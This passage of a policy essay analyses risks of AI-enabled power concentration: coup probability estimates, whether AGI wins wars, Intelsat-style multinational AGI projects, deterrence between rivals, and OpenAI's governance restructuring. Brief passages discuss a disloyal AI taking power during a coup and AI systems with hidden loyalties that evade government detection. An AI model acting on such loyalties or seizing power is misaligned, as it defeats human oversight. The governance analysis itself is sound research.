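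A third argument in the discussion was that preventing coups might be a mistake. Suppose that rule by a few people would lose a tenth of the future's value and rule by AI would lose all of it. If a coup ended the race to build AI and removed the danger of an AI takeover, it would be an improvement whenever that danger was above 10%. One participant answered that coup leaders would have to trust their AI completely, since most people would oppose them and couldn't be trusted to supervise it. A disloyal AI would then have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. If it handed power to the leaders instead, it was probably trustworthy already, so the coup had prevented very little. The argument also depends on the strong assumption that people who seize power would rule fairly well.

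### A 23% chance of rule by fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the probability that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, based on the author's own estimates. The post appeared in November 2026 on LessWrong, where "nonplus" is the author's username, and in Forethought's newsletter.

| Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 people control the future, by any route | About 23% |
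| A head of government is involved | More than half of the 23% |
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | One of the two largest routes |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company | One of the two largest routes |
| A company leader succeeds without a head of government | About 8% |

If the routes do not overlap, less than four percentage points are left for everybody else, such as military officers acting without a politician.

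The 23% estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on researchers solving alignment, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. If there were an 80% chance of superintelligence arriving, and a 60% chance of alignment being solved if it did, the overall probability would be about 11%. In most of the excluded cases, either there would be no superintelligence to fight over or the danger would come from AI that nobody controlled.

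Under the limit of 25 people, control of the future by the seven members of China's Politburo Standing Committee would count, but control by the 535 members of the US Congress would not, although most of the world would have no vote in either case.

The estimates for company leaders are fairly low because officials in their own country could notice a company's growing power and intervene. A head of government doesn't face that obstacle and already has legal authority over soldiers, police and spies. An autocrat also faces few checks at home and mainly lacks superiority abroad, which better AI might provide. A democratic leader does face checks at home, but a partnership with an AI company could provide the tools to weaken those checks and give the company a reason not to object.

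Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, gives more weight to the companies. She thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power, especially in an intelligence explosion, although the top few were within months of each other in June 2026. She expects every country's military eventually to depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI. A government might then need a company's systems to act against that company, and if those systems had a hidden loyalty, the government might not notice the danger. The 8% therefore depends heavily on whether governments keep some capable AI that the leading company did not build.

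The estimates combine nonplus's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. As an illustration of such a model, suppose there is a 40% chance that one company gets far ahead, a 25% chance that its leader then tries to seize power and a 30% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of a successful seizure. Breaking the question down makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it does not remove the guesswork. If each input were a third below its true value, the true answer would be more than three times as high. The ranges around the published figures are wide, and nobody can check the figures against past cases because there has never been a superintelligence.

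Several developments should change these estimates. A widening gap between one company's private models and everyone else's would raise the risk from that company's leader, while reliable ways to detect hidden loyalties would lower it. If China took the lead, the risk from an autocracy would rise. Laws that stopped a president from taking personal control of military AI would reduce the risk from democratic heads of government, if the courts could still enforce them.

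### Would better AI win wars?

All these routes assume that much better AI brings much greater power, but the political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that it would bring enough for them to work. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, he accepts that AGI would give a country military advantages but thinks they would be uncertain and easy to exaggerate.

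Part of his argument comes from game theory. Suppose an attacker can come through either of two valleys, and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however clever it is. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was brilliant but also a gamble, and the Allies could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might find the best available gamble and still be unable to make it safe.

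Speed would help, but in Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and netting. An army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing lost equipment. Weisiger also thinks a country with nuclear weapons could still deter attacks on its core interests, since a single successful strike would do intolerable damage. Winning the war might not be enough either, since the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

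Weisiger's case is convincing for a modest lead, but less so for the very large one that an intelligence explosion might produce. In the valleys example, superior intelligence doesn't help an attacker with only one army, but an attacker whose factories could build a second would use both valleys. Defenders also need time to invent a response, such as a better jammer, and they would have very little if the attacker's research ran ten times as fast as theirs. Weisiger sees cyberattacks as the most plausible exception, but thinks AGI would have no reliable way to reach systems with no outside connections. The Stuxnet worm reached such systems at an Iranian nuclear site more than fifteen years ago, although disabling a whole country would be much harder.

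His argument also concerns wars between states. A president who seized power in Washington would not have to defeat a foreign army or survive a nuclear strike, and the soldiers most able to resist might already have been replaced. So Weisiger's doubts apply mainly to an autocracy overpowering the democracies, and to the rulers of one powerful country going on to rule the world. Even in those cases, nuclear weapons do more to protect governments from each other than to protect citizens from their own governments. If a small group seized power in each of three nuclear states, the three groups could leave each other alone and still have fewer than 25 members in total.

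### If attack is cheaper than defence

A different objection is that some concentration of power may be necessary. AI might make it possible to build weapons that are cheap, enormously destructive and very hard to defend against. Defenders have to prepare for every kind of attack, because an attacker can pick whichever one they neglect. For example, a government could spend hundreds of billions on missile defences, and an attacker could still deliver a bomb in a shipping container.

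Training an AI of a given ability also gets cheaper over time, so more people could eventually obtain such weapons. Deterrence can work among a few governments that want to survive, but it works badly among thousands of groups, some of which may be reckless or suicidal. If each holder has a one in a thousand chance of starting a catastrophe in a given year, the yearly risk is about 0.5% with five holders and 63% with a thousand. On this view, a central authority, perhaps the United States and China acting together, must get far enough ahead to stop others from ever acquiring these capabilities. Everyone else could still use AI for medicine and most other purposes once the authority had made it safe.

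Defenders of this plan can also argue that life under the authority might be comfortable. If AI made the world vastly richer, a tiny share of the wealth could give everyone an excellent life, and only some of the rulers would have to care enough to pay for it. Suppose each ruler has a 30% chance of being that generous. The chance that at least one of ten rulers is generous is then 97%. With a single ruler it is only 30%, so the argument is weakest where power is most concentrated. People who seize power may also be less generous than average, and a generous minority would need some way to stop the others from overruling it. It could threaten terrible retaliation on behalf of the public, but rulers who are comfortable might not carry out the threat. Even if they did, everyone else would depend on support that the rulers could withdraw.

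Forethought agrees that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish, but recommends sharing them with several trusted groups, such as auditors, government safety institutes and representatives of different branches of government, rather than leaving them with one actor. It also recommends that more than one of these groups monitor how the capabilities are used. AI that is good at hacking would go first to the people who secure critical systems, so that they could fix weaknesses before others found them. Forethought would usually share AI that is good at political strategy widely, because a rival with equally good advice is a useful check.

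How the groups share matters as much as how many there are. Suppose seven groups share a dangerous system, and each has a 2% chance of trying to misuse it in a given year. If each has its own copy, the chance that at least one tries is about 13%. If there is one copy and four groups must approve each use, the chance that at least four try in the same year is less than one in 100,000. Sharing control of a single copy can therefore reduce the danger of a coup without multiplying the opportunities for a leak. The calculation assumes that the groups act independently, so it would not hold if the same president appointed four of them. The arrangement would also fail if someone stole the copy, so it needs good security too.

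This does not fully answer the objection. Trusted groups can control a dangerous capability only while nobody else can build it, and falling costs would eventually let others try. Somebody would then need considerable power to inspect or restrict them. But a single central authority would have the same problem on a larger scale, because it would have to stop other nuclear-armed states from building their own AI. If Weisiger is right about deterrence, it could not do this safely by force. It would need those states to agree, and they would have little reason to accept an arrangement in which they had no say.

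Forethought accepts that centralising development in a single project could slow a race and make models harder to steal. It worries that nobody outside the project would have good enough AI to check its models, and that the project would face no competition pushing it to share them. If a government did create such a project, Forethought would want several organisations to be able to sell access to its systems, and legislators, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee it.

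## A multinational AGI project modelled on Intelsat

If a single project is going to build AGI, several governments could own it jointly and use their shares in it to restrain each other. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, takes as its precedent Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Earlier writers had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar expect AGI, like satellites, to be mainly a commercial technology that also has military importance.

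### How Intelsat worked

The United States could have built a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. But it was losing the space race to the Soviet Union and wanted to win over developing countries, and it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a system that served only rich countries. In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement founding Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, and by 1969 its satellites covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

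Intelsat's members contributed capital and received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Each member's expected use of the system determined its share of the votes. The founders estimated that use from international telephone traffic and long domestic calls, so calls to Hawaii increased the American share.

Forethought gives the initial US share of the votes as 60.1%, but it was probably 61%. The United States was guaranteed at least 50.5%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, which would shrink every founder's share in proportion. That would reduce a 61% share to 50.6%, just above the guaranteed minimum, but a 60.1% share to 49.9%, below it.

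This majority let the United States settle ordinary questions. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Europe could therefore delay a launch but not block it if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

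The allies accepted American control partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. Talks began in 1969. The new terms took effect in 1973, capping the American share at 40% and ending COMSAT's role as manager of the system. The Soviet Union launched a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after cables and regional satellites had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had removed the American government's main reason for supporting it.

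### Who could block a decision

MacAskill applied the Intelsat model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that he expects to be wrong in many details. The project would have nine founders. Five already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. Members would stop training their own frontier models, and the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI.

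The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

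The table assumes that countries hold all the shares, that every share carries a vote and that each group votes together.

| Group | Votes | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Can pass or block them alone | Can block them, but not pass them alone |
| The other eight founders | 15% | Can do neither | Can block them |
| All other countries | 33% | Can do neither | Cannot block them if the founders agree |
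| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Can do neither | Can block them, but not pass them |

Suppose the eight allies have equal shares of about 1.9% each, and the United States wants to deploy a new model. If five allies agree, six founders are in favour, with 61.4% of the votes, and the United States needs another 5.3 percentage points from the remaining countries. If one of the five allies changes its mind, the proposal fails even if every country outside the founding group supports it. Any four allies can therefore block a major decision, although together they hold only 7.5% of the votes.

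The two-thirds vote is a weak check on the United States, which could hold two-thirds of the votes by itself. Until the project sells the 23%, only 77% of the equity has an owner, and the American 52% is 67.5% of that. The result is the same if companies buy the whole 23%, because their shares carry no votes. In both cases, only the rule about six founders would restrain the United States. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This may be an oversight, but under the draft the United States could choose the AI's values by itself on the first day.

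The draft's list of major decisions also omits starting a new training run. Adopting a general safety policy would require two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could decide to train a much stronger model. If "deploy" means release to customers, the allies could keep a dangerous model off the market, but the project could still use it for research.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it. If American troops occupied the data centres in Texas, the allies could shut down those centres and refuse to unlock another copy. However, a model normally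 has to be unlocked while it is running, so whoever controlled the building might be able to copy it during that time. A government that planned to break the agreement would also look for a way to disable the switches first.

### What the other countries would get

A country would be in good standing if it had not attacked any member and had verifiably not trained a model with more than 10^27 calculations without permission. It would receive limited access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would stop all AI-related trade with countries not in good standing.

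Countries in good standing would split half of their 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population. Suppose about 190 countries qualify and the project earns $1 trillion a year in profit. Kenya would receive roughly $600 million, or $11 per person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive $26,000 per person. The American share would be about $1,500 per person, although Americans would also have paid most of the costs.

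Few of these countries would have much say in governance. Kenya's share of the investment would be about 0.06%, and only countries with more than 1% would get a board seat. The plan shares the benefits and some of the access with most of the world, but leaves nearly all of the control with the founders. MacAskill calls this unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any real international control.

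### The Baruch Plan and CERN

The United States made a more ambitious offer in June 1946, when it was the only country with the atomic bomb. The financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to the production of bomb material. The authority would inspect all other atomic activities, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

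The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with a ban on the weapons first and controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954, is a less demanding model. Richer members pay more, but each has one vote, and the laboratory publishes its results and does no military work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a similar laboratory for AI in 2017, and later proposals range from shared computers for academics to a closed facility with a monopoly on frontier research. The table uses the open scientific version, which is closest to CERN.

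| | Intelsat for AGI | Baruch Plan | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders, then others who invest | All UN members | Countries that choose to fund it |
| Control of the systems | Weighted votes, with an American majority | An international authority | One vote per country |
| Treatment of outsiders | Money and limited access if they hold back | Nobody may run a dangerous programme independently | Free to use published results and to compete |
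| Enforcement | Exclusion from AI trade, with switches and encryption against members | Inspection and punishment with no veto | None against outside projects |

An open laboratory could do useful safety research, but it would not stop anyone from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, because private companies and governments could use its results to get ahead. A monopoly with CERN's voting rule would deal with that problem, but the United States would have only one vote in nine and would be unlikely to join. The Baruch Plan would have restricted everyone, but it failed because the country furthest behind would have had to accept inspection while its rival still had the bombs. Intelsat for AGI has the same weakness with respect to China. The founders could start without China's consent, but this only partly makes up for the weakness.

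### Leading first and sharing later

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a looser alliance in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually the remaining rivals would be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped this would give democracies a lasting form of the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

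This strategy needs no joint project and no treaty on votes, so it could begin at once. Part of it already has, with American export controls on chips. Its supporters can also point out that a lead allows time for safety work. A coalition three months ahead of everyone else could spend up to three months on that work without falling behind.

But the sharing comes last, when the promise to share would be easiest to break. MacAskill's consortium would at least fix everyone's equity in advance and give several countries some means of enforcing it. The strategy also assumes that the democracies stay democratic. Amodei addressed this in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he still favoured denying chips to China but also wanted firm limits on how democracies use AI, including a ban on using it for mass surveillance of their own citizens. He listed AI companies among the actors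 who might seize power.

Amodei's emphasis on speed may also have changed. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) links to his later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as an example of recent public warnings about increasingly capable systems. A coalition that slowed down would need either a large lead or an agreement with China.

### Deterrence between rivals

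Rival states might instead stop each other from getting too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would try to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying and covertly spoiling training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb them. Since every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already close to it.

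Deterrence requires no trust or shared institution, and it gives China a means of protecting itself that the consortium does not. But it depends on rivals noticing the danger in time. With a tenfold speed-up, a leader that began three months ahead would be 21 months ahead after two months, measured at its rival's pace. A government could easily take two months to discover the speed-up, confirm it and decide to attack. The speed-up might also come from better software on existing computers. Satellites would not reveal this, so a nervous government might attack a project that was doing nothing unusual.

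The consortium's switches are a milder form of the same threat, because allies could use them to stop the project without bombing it. Allies would also have people inside the project who would know more about its progress than foreign spies would. Countries outside the consortium could still only threaten sabotage, and attacking a data centre in Germany or Japan could start a war with the entire alliance.

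### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against all plans to win a race, because the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. A government races because it believes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this. But if both beliefs are true, a rival about to lose has good reason to start a war before the leader finishes. A race also leaves less time to make sure people can control the superintelligence. Even a government that won and kept control would have created a power that could overwhelm democracy at home.

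Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it can be confident that the other will too. Many people instead treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a state gets 4 points if both sides hold back, 1 if both race and nothing if only its rival races. If racing alone is worth 5, both sides will race. If the dangers of winning reduce this to 3, holding back becomes the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could give each side that confidence.

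The argument is strong against a leader who accepts all its premises, but weaker against one who thinks that control is easy or that China would never attack, because that leader still values racing alone at 5. Small changes in these values also matter. If racing alone were worth 3.9, each side would need to be about 91% confident in the other, which would require very good verification that both governments believed in.

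Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to the consortium too. China would have little reason to find a decisive lead less threatening if nine countries held it instead of one, especially when one of the nine had 52% of the votes.

### One dominant project

The most serious objection is that the consortium would create the overwhelming power it was meant to prevent. MacAskill accepts much of this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, able to raise its own army quickly and disarm everyone else. A private company would be the least likely to become one, because its government could step in. A consortium would be harder for outsiders to stop than a single country, since it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole supply chain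 for chips.

Forethought argues that if a world government might emerge, it should include several democracies, so that if one became authoritarian, the rest could oppose it. MacAskill thinks increasing the number of people represented matters most when that number is small. Going from one ruler to a hundred million citizens multiplies it by a hundred million, while going from several hundred million to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten. He also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

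This way of counting makes the exclusion of more than seven billion people seem minor. It also assumes that citizens control their governments' votes. The US president or a presidential appointee would probably cast the American 52%, so one person could make all the ordinary decisions. nonplus estimated that an alliance between a democratic leader and a leading AI company was one of the two most likely routes to rule by a tiny group. The consortium would deliberately create such an alliance and rely on a requirement for six founders' agreement to restrain it.

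A multinational project would still be safer than the same project under the United States alone, which would have no foreign founders to satisfy. It is much less clear whether it would be safer than several competing companies. MacAskill himself lists the concentration of power among his main hesitations. Competition limits what any one company can do, but a consortium would have more time to pause because no competitor would be close behind.

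### Time, and China

Intelsat's founders needed two years to negotiate their agreement, which MacAskill and Hadshar regard as fast. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, AI research speeds up tenfold about 17 months after full automation. If governments began talks only after automation, they could still be negotiating when the winner became clear. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises another note, which proposes that the United States should pause frontier development for one month when AI crosses certain thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties. One month is very little time to draft treaties, even with AI to help.

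The founders of Intelsat saved time by keeping the group small and postponing the hardest questions. MacAskill would do the same, with permanent terms to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But America's allies in Intelsat expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so they could hope for a better deal later. An intelligence explosion might instead widen the American lead in AI. The allies would then have less bargaining power when they renegotiated, and terms meant to be temporary could last indefinitely. They would do better to insist on strong rules at the start, while the United States still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and foreign researchers.

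Votes among nine governments could slow the project down once it existed, so MacAskill leaves daily decisions to the United States. But the allies cannot block any decision that goes to a simple majority for the sake of speed.

China could stay out, as the Soviet Union did. Intelsat could ignore Intersputnik, but China would be harder to ignore, because its best model was only about three months behind the best public American ones in December 2026. MacAskill wants the project to train models with three to ten times more computing power than companies would use otherwise. That would widen the gap, but it would also give China a reason to hurry, steal the models or attack. China would gain little control by joining, since the founders could outvote it on everything even if it bought the whole 23% on sale. The promise to respect its sovereignty might matter more to China, but it would have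 to believe that the members would keep that promise once they had the power to break it.

A consortium with China as a founder could reduce the danger of war, and the Manhattan Trap gives both sides a reason to want a consortium. But including China would give an authoritarian government influence over the AI's values. A limited agreement on inspections and the size of training runs would avoid this, because the two countries would not have to build anything together.

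### Where governments stood in 2026

No government had proposed anything like Intelsat for AGI by the end of 2026. Governments discussed testing, reporting and common standards instead, and the broadest discussions took place at the United Nations. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance ended in Geneva on July 7, and the next session is due in New York in May 2027. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global mechanism and for better access for the billions of people without AI. The Center on International Cooperation thinks the UN's strength is that all countries take part on formally equal terms, but this also makes substantial agreement hard.

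Developing countries have a practical reason to want a larger say. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the meeting that countries in the global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI, audit its safety and set standards, according to Wang and Chen (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*. A seat in an international body is less useful to a country that cannot check what the other members tell it. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance went further in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), demanding an approach to AI led by the global South. These are civil-society groups, and governments may not want the same things. Some campaigners also want a global citizens' assembly that would bypass governments.

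In September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, but nobody from the United States or China. They called for independent testing before deployment and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain thresholds. OpenAI had endorsed an international body in June.

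Five days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a legal form for such cooperation when he urged the UN to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Like the UN's climate convention, it could set out principles and create institutions first, and leave detailed obligations for later. Balakrishnan thought it was too late for a halt, and wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, not only those with the best models or the most money. MacAskill's plan also postpones hard questions, but it starts with the powerful countries and gives the others a share of the profits. Singapore's would include every country from the start, though those with the most advanced AI might then sign only weak rules or none.

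Separately, the United States and China have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November, as Berkowitz reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed on a channel for handling incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could prevent a misunderstanding from becoming an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

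A smaller group made the most detailed commitments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that signed on November 9. The companies promised to have ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and the signatories agreed to develop common evaluation methods. The declaration gives no state the power to order a shutdown in another country, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

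All eight allies in MacAskill's plan except New Zealand and South Korea signed the September call, the Paris declaration or both. The Netherlands, which signed both, is home to ASML, whose chipmaking machines the United States cannot yet replace. This group could therefore bargain for much more than common standards.

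## OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic's trust and the Windfall Clause

Governments have not agreed to build AGI together, so the companies that might build it still decide how much to share. A company can try to bind itself in advance by letting an outside body choose its directors, limiting what its investors may earn, or signing a contract to give away part of its future profits. But the people who set up these restraints can usually loosen them, and they have more reason to do so as the company becomes more valuable.

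### An email about dictatorship

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2017 its founders had realised that donations would not pay for the computers they needed, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Elon Musk, one of the founders, wanted to run it and own most of it. On September 20, 2017, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected in an email to Musk and Sam Altman. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, and Futurism quoted that sentence when the email became evidence in court.

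Sutskever and Brockman warned Musk that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had told them he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown that he did. They had doubts about Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them asking him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

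The email was written during a struggle over who would be in charge, and its writers had their own positions to protect, but their reasoning is sound. A person's assurances are poor protection against a structure that would let them rule, because AGI may arrive years later and people change their minds. The negotiation failed, and Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI maintains that Musk never treated it as an independent nonprofit and had its researchers help with Tesla's self-driving software.

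### Stepping aside and capping returns

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power" and said its primary duty was to humanity. It also worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start assisting it.

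Suppose two companies are close to AGI, and each would like six months to test its system but feels able to take only two because the other might finish first. If the company that is behind drops out, the leader can take the six months, but the company dropping out has to admit that it is behind and trust the leader. OpenAI would have judged both points itself and left the details to agreements negotiated case by case, so a rival that met the conditions would have had no contract to enforce. Investors in a company that stopped competing could also lose most of their money, which gives its managers a strong reason to decide that no rival qualifies.

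The limit on investors' returns was more concrete. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and later investors less. Everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. *The Economist* later reported that OpenAI had agreed to raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 600 times within ten years.

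The nonprofit's board used its control in November 2023, when it fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and many of them had a sale of their shares planned soon after. Within days, Altman was back as chief executive and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review found the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The episode therefore did not test whether the board could stop a dangerous model. But a board that wanted to stop one would face the same employees and investors, who would again have a lot of money at stake.

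### The October 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have received shares and used them to fund causes such as health and education, but it would have lost control of the business.

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and others, including Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and OpenAI needed these two to raise no objection. In their open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, the signatories argued that the nonprofit existed to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and that no amount of money could serve this purpose as well as control of a company that might build AGI. They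 also objected that the new company's directors could balance the mission against profit, that investors would keep gains that the caps had reserved for the public, and that the attorneys general would lose much of their power over the business.

OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would be stronger because it would grow richer as the company succeeded. It added that Anthropic and Musk's xAI were also public benefit corporations but had no nonprofit to support. This reply addressed money, but the main complaint was about control. In May, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The letter's organisers were not satisfied, because choosing the directors would achieve little if those directors could put profit first.

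The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The table compares the main terms.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Governs the for-profit subsidiary | Appoints and removes every director of the company |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Unlimited |
| Nonprofit's share of the gains | Everything above the caps | 26% of the equity, and more if the share price rises over tenfold in 15 years |
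| Directors' duty | The mission comes before profit | Balance the two, but consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Halting a release | Within the board's general powers | An explicit power of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee |

Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Microsoft's earlier licence had excluded AGI, but OpenAI extended it to cover models built after AGI, until 2032.

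The signatories won significant concessions on control. Stokel-Walker reports that the agreement with California lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The attorneys general also insisted on the rule that directors must disregard profit on safety matters, which partly answers the objection about trading the mission against profit. The rule may be hard to enforce, because directors who want to release a model for commercial reasons can usually give other reasons.

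The public may have lost a great deal when OpenAI replaced its profit caps, which were a way to share the gains from AGI, with a 26% stake for the nonprofit. Suppose the caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but its stake would be worth $130 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but its stake would be worth $2.6 trillion, before any extra shares. The new terms are worse for the nonprofit if OpenAI is worth more than about $1.35 trillion and better if it is worth less, as it might be if AGI turns out to be an ordinary business.

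The stake also gives the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a financial reason to avoid delays. If halting a release reduced OpenAI's value by $50 billion, the Foundation would lose $13 billion. Many of its directors sit on the company's board too. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept at least two of the Foundation's directors somewhat apart from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined it in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

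OpenAI may also try to renegotiate the terms. A critic who spoke to Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should the company's structure make its shares hard to sell at a good price. OpenAI has changed its formal commitments before. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement around the time of the restructuring. The deletion probably matters less than the legal terms, which do mention safety, but it suggests that OpenAI sees its mission as open to change.

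### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

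OpenAI won without the jury deciding whether it had kept its founding promise, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Deadlines for suing can make promises like OpenAI's hard to enforce, because a company can move away from its mission in small steps over many years. Someone who sues after the first step may have no clear violation to point to, but by the time there is one, it may be too late to challenge the early steps.

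Musk was also an odd defender of the public interest, because he owned a competitor and his demand for control had alarmed Sutskever and Brockman. Most members of the public could not have brought the case, and the attorneys general, who could have, had already chosen to negotiate.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

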